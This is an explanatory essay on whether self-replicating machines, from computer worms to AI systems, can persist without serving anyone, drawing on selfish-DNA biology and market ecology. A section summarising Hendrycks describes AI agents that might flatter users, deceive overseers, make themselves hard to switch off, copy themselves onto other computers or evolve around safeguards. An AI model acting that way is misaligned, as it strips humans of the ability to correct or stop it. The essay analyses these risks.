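# Whether self-replicating artificial systems would persist without a functional niche

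## What it means for a machine to replicate, to be useful and to have a niche

A self-replicating system is an artificial system that makes copies of itself, always with some help from its surroundings. The familiar examples are computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to another across a network. Scientists have also built simple blocks that link up into duplicates of an existing chain, and engineers have sketched factories that would build more factories. The idea is older than computers. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote about evolving machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

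People disagree about whether a self-replicating machine would last if it served nobody, partly because such a machine resembles both a virus and a toaster. A virus lasts because infected cells make more of it, even though it does nothing for them in return. Toasters last because people buy them. If people stopped, factories would stop making toasters, and nobody would replace the old ones as they broke. A self-replicating machine comes out of a workshop like a toaster but multiplies like a virus, so both comparisons are partly right. A good part of the disagreement, though, comes from writers using the same words for different things.

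### Replicators and what selects them

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, compares two definitions of a replicator. The biologist Richard Dawkins called it "anything of which copies are made", and the philosopher David Hull called it an entity that "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". Godfrey-Smith warns that a loose reading would include human thumbs, which appear in every generation and resemble the thumbs before them. It helps to define a replicator more strictly, as anything whose structure some process copies, so that the copies can give rise to further copies. A thumb does not qualify, because a parent with a scarred thumb does not have children with scarred thumbs. Genes and computer programs do, because when one is altered, the cell or computer that copies it copies the alteration too.

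A toaster replicates only indirectly, because no toaster serves as the pattern for the next one. The factory works from drawings, which engineers copy and amend from model to model. Hull used a second term, "interactor", for the thing whose interactions with its environment cause some replicators to be copied more than others. The toaster's design is the replicator and the toaster itself is the interactor, since sales depend on how well it makes toast.

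A replicator's fitness is the average number of copies it leaves that can themselves replicate. A computer worm that sends out a thousand copies, all too damaged to replicate, has a fitness of zero.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring take after their parents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Bacteria in a hospital meet them, and so do spaniels in a kennel, where a breeder chooses which dogs mate. Saying that machines "evolve by natural selection" therefore tells us very little, and selection by a breeder needs a different name from selection without one.

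In selection for replication, variants become common because they get themselves copied more. When doctors give an antibiotic, the bacteria that happen to resist it go on dividing while the rest die, without anyone choosing which survive. An artificial example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Under selection for usefulness, designs become common because users or makers choose to copy them for what they do. Dogs are the standard biological example. Breeders wanted obedience, and Boudry and Friederich note that people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Almost any consumer product is also selected this way. Toasters that burn bread stop selling, and their makers drop the design.

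Some change is neither. Drift is random change in inherited features that selection does not act on. Godfrey-Smith holds that a gene could be neutral for ever, changing only by drift, and still be a replicator. The comments that programmers leave in source code are in much the same position: no computer executes them, people copy them along with the rest, and slips in the wording can pile up without consequence. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, draw the line by cause. In natural selection inherited differences bring about the differences in reproductive success, and in drift they do not. (Their phrase "selection for function" has nothing to do with usefulness to people. It refers to the way that arrangements which hold together accumulate over time, minerals and stars included, whether or not anything copies them.)

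Boudry and Friederich call it domestication when people decide which variants may reproduce, and say that a lineage goes feral when it starts reproducing without human control. House cats are somewhere in between, since most choose their own mates. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

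The two camps disagree about whether selection by many uncoordinated people counts as domestication. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can download an AI model and modify it, so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape what spreads that the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that medieval crop varieties were also bred by thousands of uncoordinated people, and that this was still breeding. On this narrow point he seems to be right, since a program that hobbyists copy for many different reasons still stops spreading when they all lose interest. It may do plenty of harm in the meantime, because domestication in this sense means only that people decide what gets copied, and they can choose to breed something dangerous, as they do with fighting dogs.

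Farmers changed traits without weakening their control over reproduction, but selecting AI systems for cognitive capacity may weaken that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the argument by Müller and colleagues.

### Help from the surroundings

Taylor and Dorin write that "no system is truly self-reproducing" in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the subject. A suitable structure and a suitable environment together produce the copies. This is also true of living things. Lewontin objected to calling genes self-replicating because proteins make the copies, using the gene as a model. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the example of the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy. It needs proteins and fats from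 the cell to multiply, and the cell cannot multiply without it.

Replicating systems differ in how much of the copying they leave to their surroundings. In *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, the computer scientists Webster and Malcolm classify reproducers by whether they carry their own description and whether they carry the machinery that turns a description into a copy. The self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on a grid of cells has both, in the form of a tape of instructions and an arm that builds what the tape specifies. T4, a virus that infects bacteria, carries its description and injects it into a cell, whose machinery makes the copies. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, has the machinery and can build another compiler if someone supplies the source code. A page of writing has neither, but a photocopier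 can still copy it.

Taylor and Dorin explain in their closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, that a machine can be simpler if it leaves more of the job to its environment, but can reproduce in a wider range of places if it controls more of the process itself. Whether a machine counts as self-replicating therefore depends heavily on the materials it is given. Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* compares two versions of a proposed nanofactory, one fed on refined chemicals and one on ready-made blocks. The block-fed version has perhaps a tenth as many functions and is much easier to make self-replicating, because the difficult work is done before the blocks reach it.

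Engineers call the degree of self-sufficiency closure. Taylor and Dorin separate production closure, where the machine can make every one of its own components, from material closure, where it can also gather all the raw materials from where it operates. No physical manufacturing machine of any generality has both. Partial closure can still pay well. If a machine makes a share C of what goes into a copy, Freitas and Merkle report, output per unit of outside supply rises by a factor of

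1 / (1 − C)

A machine with 90 per cent closure makes all but a tenth of its own parts, so the bought-in parts that would make one whole machine are enough for ten. The commercial case for such a machine could be excellent, but it would stop copying itself as soon as the supply of bought-in parts ended.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the word "autoproductive" for equipment that can be used to make a duplicate of itself, but only with substantial outside help. His example was a blacksmith's tools. Freitas and Merkle dislike the word because "auto" means "self" and such equipment cannot copy itself unaided. They treat outside help as a matter of degree, and low closure, or self-sufficiency, in any one respect is enough to keep a system dependent.

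That is fair as engineering, but whether a system persists depends less on how much help it needs than on whether the helper can withhold it. T4 needs as much outside help as the blacksmith's tools do, arguably more, but the bacterium it infects cannot withhold that help as a blacksmith can.

Taylor and Dorin also sort self-replicating systems by what they are for:

- **Standard-replicators** build faithful copies of themselves, and the definition asks nothing more of them.
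- **Evo-replicators** pass on variations that natural selection can act on, so that their descendants may acquire abilities no designer gave them.
- **Maker-replicators** manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves.

Work on hardware has mostly aimed at maker-replicators, and work on software at evo-replicators. People who build maker-replicators want the goods the machines produce and usually regard evolution as a danger to design out, while researchers who build evo-replicators often hope for behaviour they did not specify. A single machine can be both, as von Neumann's was in theory. A maker-replicator has a job from the start, but a standard-replicator may have none.

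### Two senses of niche

Having a niche can mean having a job, but ecologists have used the word in several other ways. According to the short history in *The species chromatogram*, Charles Elton in 1927 meant a species' role in the food chain, and Evelyn Hutchinson in 1957 meant the set of environmental conditions in which a species can grow, maintain itself and reproduce. *Can They Make It on Their Own?* expresses Hutchinson's version through the net reproductive rate, r, which is above zero inside the niche, where the population grows, and zero on its boundary. Outside the niche, deaths outnumber births and the population dies out unless something else intervenes. *Conceptualising research environments using biological niche concepts* notes that the word has since spread to business studies, where it usually suggests a gap in a market.

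For machines two of these meanings need to stay apart. A functional niche is a job that someone else wants done and will support a system for doing. An ecological niche is a set of conditions in which a replicator can be copied at least as fast as it is lost, whether or not it does anyone a service. (Elton's role in the food chain is not a functional niche. Wolves have such a role, but the deer are not paying for it.)

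A functional niche is one way of getting an ecological niche. Toaster designs persist because people want toast and buy new toasters as the old ones fail. A computer worm can persist without doing anything useful if enough computers have the flaw it exploits. Useful machines can still decline in number if the people who want the work done will not pay for enough replacements.

The claim that a machine without a niche will disappear depends on which sense of "niche" is meant. In the ecological sense, it is true by definition, for organisms and machines alike. In the functional sense, it is an empirical claim that machines are copied as fast as they wear out only if someone wants them. This needs its own evidence, since it doesn't follow from the ecological definition. A single computer worm that spreads without anyone wanting it would be a counterexample, at least for software.

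### Three questions and a way of keeping count

Asking whether a replicator with no use would persist raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether anyone would produce it, whether anyone would maintain it, and whether it would persist without maintenance. The author of a computer worm may write it out of spite or curiosity and forget it within a week, after which only the third question remains. People gladly build and service cars, but a car that nobody services ends up as scrap. "Use" has a broad meaning here, so a device that a laboratory keeps running as an experiment has a functional niche for as long as the experimenters stay interested.

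A little arithmetic keeps the questions separate. It comes from none of the works above and is only a form of bookkeeping. Let N be the number of working copies now. Then

next period's number = N × (1 + s + u − d)

where s is copying by the system's own means, u is copying that users do or pay for, and d is the share lost in each period, all per existing copy. Help that the surroundings cannot withhold belongs under s, so a worm's use of other people's computers counts there. So does an email virus that spreads when someone opens an attachment, since that person never chose to copy it. Take the users away and u is zero. The number then holds up only if s is at least d, which is the edge of Hutchinson's niche.

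A tool with s = 0, u = 0.2 and d = 0.1 grows in number by 10 per cent a period while people want it. If they lose interest, u falls to 0 and the stock shrinks by 10 per cent a period, halving in about 6.6 periods. The decline can be faster, because users often maintain the tool as well as buy it. If their departure also doubles the losses to 0.2, the stock halves in about 3.1 periods.

A worm with no users, s = 0.3 and d = 0.1 grows in number by 20 per cent a period and doubles in just under four periods. If the owners of the infected computers then start repairing them and d rises to 0.35, the number of copies falls by 5 per cent a period, even though the program and the rate at which it copies itself haven't changed.

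The same figures give a measure of fitness. An average copy of the worm lasts 1/d periods and makes s copies in each, so it leaves s/d copies over its lifetime. That is three before the repairs and about 0.86 after them. Freitas and Merkle call a measure of this kind the "lifetime reproductive ratio". A lineage with a ratio below one is dying out, but the decline can be slow. The worm's numbers fall by 5 per cent a period after the repairs, so they take more than thirteen periods to halve, twice as long as the abandoned tool's. Finding old copies still running is therefore weak evidence that a replicator is persisting, because it doesn't show whether new copies are replacing the ones that disappear.

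The formula does not cover the first question, about production. If there are no copies to start with, it gives zero, so somebody has to make the first one. But where s exceeds d, one maker may be enough, and showing that almost nobody has a reason to build the system would then not help much. One maker is not certain to be enough, because the formula deals in averages, and a lineage of two or three copies can die out by chance even when s exceeds d. The rates also change. As a worm spreads, for example, it runs short of uninfected computers, which lowers s.

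Where people do most of the copying, selection favors variants that please users better, since these have a higher u. Where u is zero, selection acts only on differences in s and d. Selection also requires variants, and Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves without any source of mutation. Such a worm cannot adapt when repairs push d above s, so its population keeps shrinking unless someone rewrites it or the repairs let up.

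## The view that copying is enough

Some biologists and AI researchers think that a replicator can last without being useful to anyone. The best-known source is Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which begins with molecules in the early oceans, before there were any organisms. Once a molecule happened to make copies of itself, the kinds that lasted longest, copied fastest and copied most accurately became common, even though they were of no use to anything else. Bodies came later, because genes that built them left more copies than genes that didn't.

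In Dawkins's view, a piece of DNA can persist without doing anything for the animal that carries it, as long as it has some way of getting into the next generation. Biologists usually ask how DNA benefits the animal, and it was a puzzle at the time that most animals and plants carry far more DNA than they seem to need. Dawkins applied his view to this puzzle in a short passage, suggesting that the surplus might be a parasite or a harmless passenger.

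### Selfish DNA

Two papers in the same issue of *Nature* in April 1980 turned that suggestion into a theory. One was *Selfish DNA*, by the chemist Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. *Selfish DNA* defined its subject as DNA that spreads by forming extra copies of itself within the genome (an organism's full set of DNA) and makes no specific contribution to the organism. Orgel and Crick pointed out that some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, and found it totally implausible that a salamander needs 20 times as many different genes.

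The biologists Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza wrote the other paper. *Quote of the day* (White, 2012) reproduces a passage in which they describe cells as environments where DNA sequences replicate, mutate and evolve. A sequence can become common by helping the organism have more offspring. It can also become common through any mutation that makes it more likely to survive inside cells, even if the organism doesn't benefit. Doolittle and Sapienza argued that if biologists can show that a sequence spreads in this second way, they need no further explanation for its origin or continued existence.

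A mobile element is a stretch of DNA that can insert a new copy of itself elsewhere in the genome. An ordinary gene on one chromosome of a pair reaches half of the offspring on average. If a mobile element has copied itself onto a second pair, three-quarters of the offspring inherit at least one copy, and with a third copy on yet another pair, seven-eighths do. The element therefore becomes more common in the population even though its carriers have no more children than anyone else. Partly for this reason, Orgel and Crick expected selfish DNA to spread faster than a normal gene with a small advantage.

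Copying useless DNA burdens the cell, but only slightly. A sequence of 1,000 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, is a millionth of a genome of a billion. Orgel and Crick calculated that if the harm is proportional to the sequence's length, carriers have a disadvantage of one in a million, and competition takes several million generations to eliminate the sequence. Suppose the sequence adds a copy of itself once in 10,000 generations. In the notation used earlier, s is then 0.0001 and d is 0.000001, so even this slow copying outpaces the losses, and the number of copies doubles about every 7,000 generations.

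The growth has a limit. When selfish DNA rivals useful DNA in bulk, the cost is no longer negligible, and the organisms carrying most of it lose out to others. Orgel and Crick expected a moving balance, in which one kind of selfish DNA spreads, its hosts evolve defences, its copies decay, and another kind starts up. (A host is the cell, computer or organisation whose resources a replicator uses for copying.)

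The words "selfish" and "junk" annoyed people, so in December 1980 Orgel, Crick and Sapienza suggested "parasitic DNA" instead in a follow-up paper, *Selfish DNA*. They also conceded that "no contribution" had been too strict a condition, since DNA with a small effect on the organism, good or bad, could still be common because of its own copying. They proposed calling a repeated sequence parasitic only if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, rather than because the individuals that carry it reproduce more.

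This is also a good test for machines, because it separates selection for replication from selection for usefulness without requiring the replicator to be completely useless. A computer worm that happened to fix a fault on the machines it infected would still be a parasite if fixing the fault had nothing to do with its spread.

### How much of it found a use

At least half of the human genome comes from selfish elements, according to *The Diverse Evolutionary Histories of Domesticated Metaviral Capsid Genes in Mammals*. If most of that DNA had turned out to be useful to its host, the theory would have lost its best example.

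Some selfish DNA now has a function in its host. Orgel and Crick said it would be surprising if organisms never found a use for any of it, and compared the change to an infestation that becomes a partnership. One well-known example is syncytin-1, a protein that helps cells in the human placenta fuse. *Co-option of an endogenous retrovirus (LTR7-HERVH) in early human embryogenesis* recounts that its gene came from a virus that had inserted itself into the genome. According to *From Defenders to Hosts*, all the major classes of mobile element have contributed sequences that their hosts now use.

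Estimates of how much of the DNA has become useful to the organism depend heavily on what researchers count. In *The Majority of Primate-Specific Regulatory Sequences Are Derived from Transposable Elements*, Jacques, Jeyakani and Bourque (2013) found that 44 per cent of open chromatin regions, where DNA is loosely packed and proteins can reach it, lay in mobile elements. But a region can be open without doing anything for the organism, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

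Lowe and Haussler (2012), in *29 Mammalian Genomes Reveal Novel Exaptations of Mobile Elements*, used a stricter measure. They searched for pieces of mobile elements that natural selection has kept from changing, which suggests that changes there do harm. They found more than 280,000 probable gene switches, totalling about 7 million base pairs. If half of a genome of three billion base pairs comes from mobile elements, these switches make up about 0.5% of that half.

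The more recent *Gene regulatory innovations from transposable elements in primate cerebellum development* (Yamada, Sepp and colleagues, 2026) falls in between. Of 557,491 candidate control regions in the human cerebellum, 17.6 per cent overlapped with mobile elements, well below the elements' 45 per cent share of the genome. The figure was 5 per cent for regions that humans share with other mammals and 62 per cent for regions found only in humans. Some of the human-only regions may be new and useful, while others may be recent accidents that selection has not yet removed.

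*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* estimates that between 7.1 and 9.2 per cent of the whole genome is under this sort of selection. The ENCODE project, a large survey of biochemical activity in human DNA, had classed 80 per cent as "functional", but *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* points out that ENCODE counted any region that showed the kinds of activity it mapped. *The extent of functionality in the human genome* defends the high figure, objecting that the low ones depend on treating mobile elements as a sample of functionless DNA, which is the point in dispute.

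That objection has some merit, and the share of the DNA in use may be larger than the low estimates. A larger share would not weaken the 1980 argument much, though, because a use that came later cannot explain how the DNA originally spread. For example, the syncytin-1 gene came from a virus that had no function in the placenta when it entered the genome.

*Navigating the brain and aging* reports that fewer than 0.05 per cent of the mobile elements in humans can still move, and that new insertions usually become permanent through drift. The rest have stopped making extra copies of themselves. They remain because a dividing cell copies all of its DNA, whatever it contains, though mutations are slowly scrambling them. The human genome is therefore excellent evidence that useless DNA can spread and then persist for millions of years, but weaker evidence that a lineage of active copiers can last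 that long.

### Computer viruses and the question of life

Computers and cells both copy almost any information that reaches them, without checking whether it is useful, and then carry out the copied instructions regardless of what they do. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, draws on an essay by Dawkins in calling the insides of both "virus-friendly". In 1999 the Melissa virus reportedly infected more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks. Ackley notes that when designers built the first personal computers, essentially no viruses were circulating and protection would have cost money and delayed the product, so he doesn't attribute the vulnerability to stupidity.

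A computer virus, in the usual sense, is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1994) asked whether viruses are alive and checked them against nine properties that other researchers had proposed as marks of life.

| Property | Spafford's verdict on computer viruses |
|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, not a particular object | Near match, though "space" is doubtful |
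| Self-reproduction | Seems to fit, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | The most obvious match |
| Metabolism | No; the computer uses the energy |
| Functional interaction with surroundings | Yes |
| Parts that depend on one another | Yes, but a dismantled virus works again once reassembled |
| Stability when surroundings change | Yes |
| Ability to evolve | No; programmers make the changes |
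| Growth | Yes; infected systems roughly doubled each year |

He concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that nobody could refine them into living things without drastically altering the definition of life.

Ackley thinks it is at least worth treating computer viruses as if they were alive. Spafford argues that a virus has no metabolism because the computer would use just as much electricity running a game. Ackley replies that this is irrelevant because, while a program is running, the processor spends its energy on that program's instructions.

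Whether a computer virus truly reproduces itself hardly matters for its persistence. Spafford compares a virus to the blueprints of a photocopier, which don't build anything by themselves. By that standard the bacterial virus T4 doesn't reproduce either, yet it is abundant. Spafford expected existing computer viruses to keep spreading for many years even if nobody wrote new ones. That forecast can be tested against the record of abandoned worms.

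Spafford's verdict on evolution matters more, because a virus that cannot adapt needs programmers for more than its first copy. Some of the viruses he describes behaved in lifelike ways. DenZuk, for example, searched for copies of an older virus called Brain and overwrote them, but a programmer had written that behaviour into it. Some viruses scrambled their own code to avoid detection, but Spafford found that this changed their appearance, not what they did.

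### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the same reasoning to systems that might adapt without a programmer's help. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, comes down to seven steps:

1. AI systems vary. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many systems and not just one.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and one system can imitate another. Exact copying isn't necessary.
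3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems, and acts more strongly the faster they change, the more variety there is and the harder their makers compete.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others.
6. The things that make animals cooperate will not protect people. Returning favours, for instance, makes sense for an AI only while humans have something to offer it.
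7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, with no reason to serve people.

"Selfish" here implies no intention or malice. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. This behavior evolved because the flukes that caused it reached more livers than their rivals did.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to grant. The argument depends mainly on the fifth, which holds because selection favours whatever leads to more copies, and usefulness is only one such trait. Hendrycks names several others. An AI may spread because it seems useful, perhaps by telling its users what they want to hear. It may be so entangled in a company's daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off, or it may be able to copy itself onto other computers. In the terms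 used earlier, usefulness and flattery both raise u, the copying that users pay for. Being hard to switch off lowers d. Copying itself onto other computers raises s, and if s exceeds d, the system can persist without users.

This supports Hendrycks's claim that a successful system *need not* be useful. It doesn't show that useless systems will outcompete useful ones, or even that any will survive. For that, systems must have other ways to get copied that are at least as easy as doing something people want. Toasters have no other ways to get copied, since they can't, for example, make themselves hard to unplug.

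Hendrycks's own example of web browsers evolving under competition shows how much this matters. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer considerable shelter from that competition, because some websites required the browser and users could not remove it. This kept it going for a while even though it was worse than its rivals. But more and more sites stopped working properly in it, and it did not survive the loss of its users. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

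Hendrycks accepts that many evolving things, such as political parties, cannot exist without humans. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act. Unlike a browser, a capable agent might persuade people to keep it, deceive its overseers, or acquire resources of its own. So his argument depends on a claim about what AI systems will be able to do as well as on the Darwinian one.

An obvious reply is that people will choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose dogs, but Hendrycks does not separate artificial from natural selection. In his view, a company that picks the AI most likely to keep it in business is only doing what competition requires, so nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection. Ackley had similarly written that market forces are "in effect regulated evolutionary forces", and that in a large enough system nobody is in charge.

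Proponents of this view are probably right that firms have less choice than they appear to. But competition, like breeding by thousands of uncoordinated farmers, can change a product in ways nobody intended while leaving it dependent on the people who want it.

The word "selfish" causes a similar difficulty. Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument more briefly, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Both kinds of system do what somebody asked for, so they have a functional niche, and a lucrative one. A world full of AI systems that were selfish in this sense could be very bad for most people even if every system did what its customers wanted.

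AI systems that nobody wants would last only if AI took over the work of keeping them running. Hendrycks expects something like this. In his account, companies hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind, until AI systems are developing the next generation and the process can continue without people. That may well happen, but it is a forecast about technology and business, and Lewontin's conditions would hold even if it never did.

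### The host still has to be there

Even the most successful parasites need someone or something else to maintain their hosts. *Host-transposable element coexistence* (Chambeyron, Pélisson and colleagues, 2026) explains that mobile genetic elements can fail in two opposite ways. If the host suppresses a family of elements too well, mutations destroy the remaining copies faster than new ones appear, and the family dies out. If the elements multiply too freely, they damage the host and endanger themselves.

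Computer viruses have had the second problem. Spafford describes early ones that infected the same program repeatedly, using up memory until somebody noticed. Later virus writers made their viruses mark each infected file and skip any file already marked.

Orgel and Crick argued that selfish DNA can spread because cells have to copy DNA anyway. A cell that stopped copying DNA would be rid of its parasites but would have no descendants. Parasitic RNA in laboratory experiments similarly depends on other molecules to copy it.

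Unlike cells, computers don't make more of themselves. People build, power and replace them because they are useful. A computer virus depends on this arrangement without contributing to it, so it can persist without a functional niche of its own only because its host has one. Nobody has to want the virus, but if people stopped wanting the computers it infects, the number of hosts would shrink and s would eventually fall to zero, however well the virus was written.

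Hendrycks considers using this kind of dependence as a safeguard, with developers building AI systems that cannot function properly or spread unless people are doing well. He thinks this could help in the short term, but that evolutionary pressure may eventually produce systems that get around it.

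## The view that machines last only while someone wants them

Many engineers and philosophers think machines normally depend on people, and see little sign of that changing. They argue that building a useless self-replicating machine would take a lot of work for no benefit, and that people tend to copy the machines somebody wants. Few of them claim that a useless self-replicating machine is impossible.

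### Why engineers would leave self-replication out

Eric Drexler, who proposed the word "autoproductive", helped to start the fear of runaway machines and later argued against it. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build products atom by atom, and a worst case, which became known as "grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves without limit. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

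In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Drexler and fellow nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix found that systems that do not replicate themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. Nobody would therefore have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. People would want a desktop factory, which Drexler pictures as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. It might make the parts for another factory, but it would need outside help, just as a blacksmith's tools can make more tools only with a blacksmith, iron and coal.

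A free-range replicator, meaning a self-replicating machine able to spread in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it, would need much more equipment than the tiny fabricators inside a desktop factory. Freitas and Merkle list five capabilities that it would have to fit into one small package: moving around, keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell, carrying a complete set of its own blueprints with a computer to interpret them, breaking down whatever chemicals it finds into simple ingredients, and building with those ingredients. The fabricators only have to do the building, and they would be inert if someone took them out of the factory or unplugged them.

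Each extra capability requires equipment that has to be built into every copy, which slows the copying down. One computer can direct all the fabricators in a factory, but every member of a free-range swarm has to carry its own, and Freitas and Merkle note that this takes up significant space even at the scale of molecules. A motor adds weight and uses energy without making anything. A factory's owner can buy purified ingredients, but a machine that gets its materials from soil or leaves has to carry a small chemical plant.

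The delay compounds with each round of copying. In notes of a conversation with Phoenix, Open Philanthropy (2014) gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and, with enough ingredients, could become a billion factories in a month. Suppose that this factory consists entirely of fabricators, which make their own weight in new parts every day, while a free-range version also has a shell, motor, computer and chemical plant that make up four-fifths of its weight. Only the remaining fifth makes parts, so a copy takes five days, and one machine becomes 64 in 30 days. These proportions are invented, but a manufacturer in a hurry would clearly prefer the version made entirely of fabricators.

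Phoenix and Drexler's conclusion is about motives. Drexler accepts that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and he wishes he had given the scenario a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". In an outside review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, GiveWell agrees that someone would have to design such machines on purpose and is highly uncertain whether anyone could. Freitas and Merkle see almost no military or commercial value in them, though they mention blackmail as a possible use. However, people have built replicators for reasons other than profit.

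The argument is a good reason to doubt that a company would produce a free-range replicator, but it gives little reason to think one would die out. The features that make it a poor product, such as carrying its own blueprints and getting its own materials, would keep it multiplying after its makers lost interest.

The argument is also much weaker for software. A program can serve as its own blueprint, networks can carry it almost anywhere, and every computer it reaches supplies the memory and processing time it needs in a standard form. A worm needs some extra code to find and enter other computers, but proportionally far less than the four-fifths of its weight that a physical machine would need in extra machinery. For programs, the view that machines last only while someone wants them needs an argument that doesn't depend on how hard it is to be independent.

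### What a market selects for

Drexler had already worked on that problem with the computer scientist Mark Miller. They wanted an environment in which programs would evolve to be more useful without anyone designing each improvement. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) treat both nature and markets as ecosystems, meaning sets of evolving things that interact under common rules, and ask which behaviour the rules of each would favour.

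| | Biological ecosystem | Idealised market |
|---|---|---|
| Main resources | Living matter and energy | Goods and currency |
| How they change hands | Mostly by one organism eating another | By voluntary exchange |
| Source of variation | Mutation, usually in small steps | Invention and design, sometimes in large jumps |
| Measure of success | Control of living matter and energy | Net worth |
| Protection of identity | Little, so mimicry is common | Trademarks that nobody can forge |
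| Behaviour that tends to last | "Teeth and armor" | "Productive and wary" |

The second row matters most. A gazelle gets nothing from being eaten, so gazelles have evolved to run away and cheetahs have evolved to run faster. Plants waste energy on competition too. Trees grow tall wooden trunks mainly to get above other trees, and Miller and Drexler point out that plants that cooperated could cover the ground like moss and store that energy as sugar or oil.

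In an idealised market, nobody can take anything without the owner's consent, and nobody can rely on gifts, because a firm that gave its goods away would run out of them. The remaining way to get what you want is to offer something in return. Both sides then have a reason to make the transaction easier, which is why shops advertise to customers, whereas a gazelle has no reason to help predators find it. Producers in the same trade still compete with one another, but they do so to be the supplier that customers choose.

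The difference in variation also means that a machine can last for a while before it is useful. A species that gets worse at surviving will usually die out before it can turn into something better, but investors who are persuaded that a machine will eventually work can pay for ten years of failures. "Wanted" therefore has to include machines that are wanted for what they may become.

Miller and Drexler know that this is a simplified picture. Nature also has partnerships, such as the fungi and algae that form lichens, and human markets also have burglars. They propose isolating programs inside a computer so thoroughly that stealing from another program would be as impossible as travelling faster than light. A worm could not spread in such a system, but worms do spread on the internet because the owner of a vulnerable computer, like the gazelle, cannot refuse. The comparison therefore explains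 when each view applies more than it rebuts the view that copying is enough. Copying is enough where replicators can take what they need, but they have to offer something in return where the owners of resources can refuse.

### When customers can't tell

Sellers can also cheat, and Miller and Drexler see no way to write a rule that prevents all fraud, even for programs. They use a game to explain why fraud need not take over.

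Two traders have agreed to swap goods by leaving bags for each other to collect. If both leave full bags, each scores 3 points. If only one leaves an empty bag, the cheat scores 5 and the victim nothing. If both bags are empty, each scores 1. In a single deal, cheating scores more whatever the other trader does.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play this game against one another for about 200 rounds. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, began honestly and then copied its opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds, a program that always cheats scores 204 points against TIT FOR TAT, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, while two honest traders score 600 each. But a cheat scores 1,000 against a trader that never retaliates, so cheats do very well until they have eliminated these traders.

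Miller and Drexler expect something similar in markets. Fraud is profitable at first, then wary customers do better than trusting ones, and after that honest producers do better than frauds. This works only if customers notice that they have been cheated and can buy from someone else. Checking a product can be expensive, and people buy many things only once, so Miller and Drexler look to services such as *Consumer Reports*, which let buyers learn from one another's experience.

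### Programs that pay their way

EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had in the 1980s, shows how something can be wanted without being useful. It contained rules of thumb for solving problems, along with rules that created and judged other rules. Rules with a high score for "interestingness" received more processing time. One rule contributed nothing but reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of any rule that had already done well.

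Lenat dealt with such parasites by adjusting the rules by hand and making some of the judges unchangeable. Miller and Drexler preferred to replace the score with money that no rule could create. Each rule would pay for its processing time and for help from other rules. Two useless rules might start with 50 units each, pay each other 10 units a round for praise, and pay 1 unit each for processing. The payments for praise would cancel out, but the processing charges would use up both rules' money in 50 rounds. To keep going, they would need money from someone outside the pair, who would presumably expect something in return.

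This leads to what Miller and Drexler call a direct market, in which a successful program would collect its own fees, use them to buy more processing power and make slightly altered copies of itself. In an ordinary market, the money from a successful design goes to the people who own or use it, and they decide whether to copy it. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that in these respects a direct market is more like nature than human markets are.

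Such a program would be a self-replicating system under selection for usefulness. A program that nobody paid would run out of money and stop, even with no breeder deciding which programs could reproduce. Although the program copies itself, its copying belongs under u rather than s in the terms used earlier, because its customers could withhold the money.

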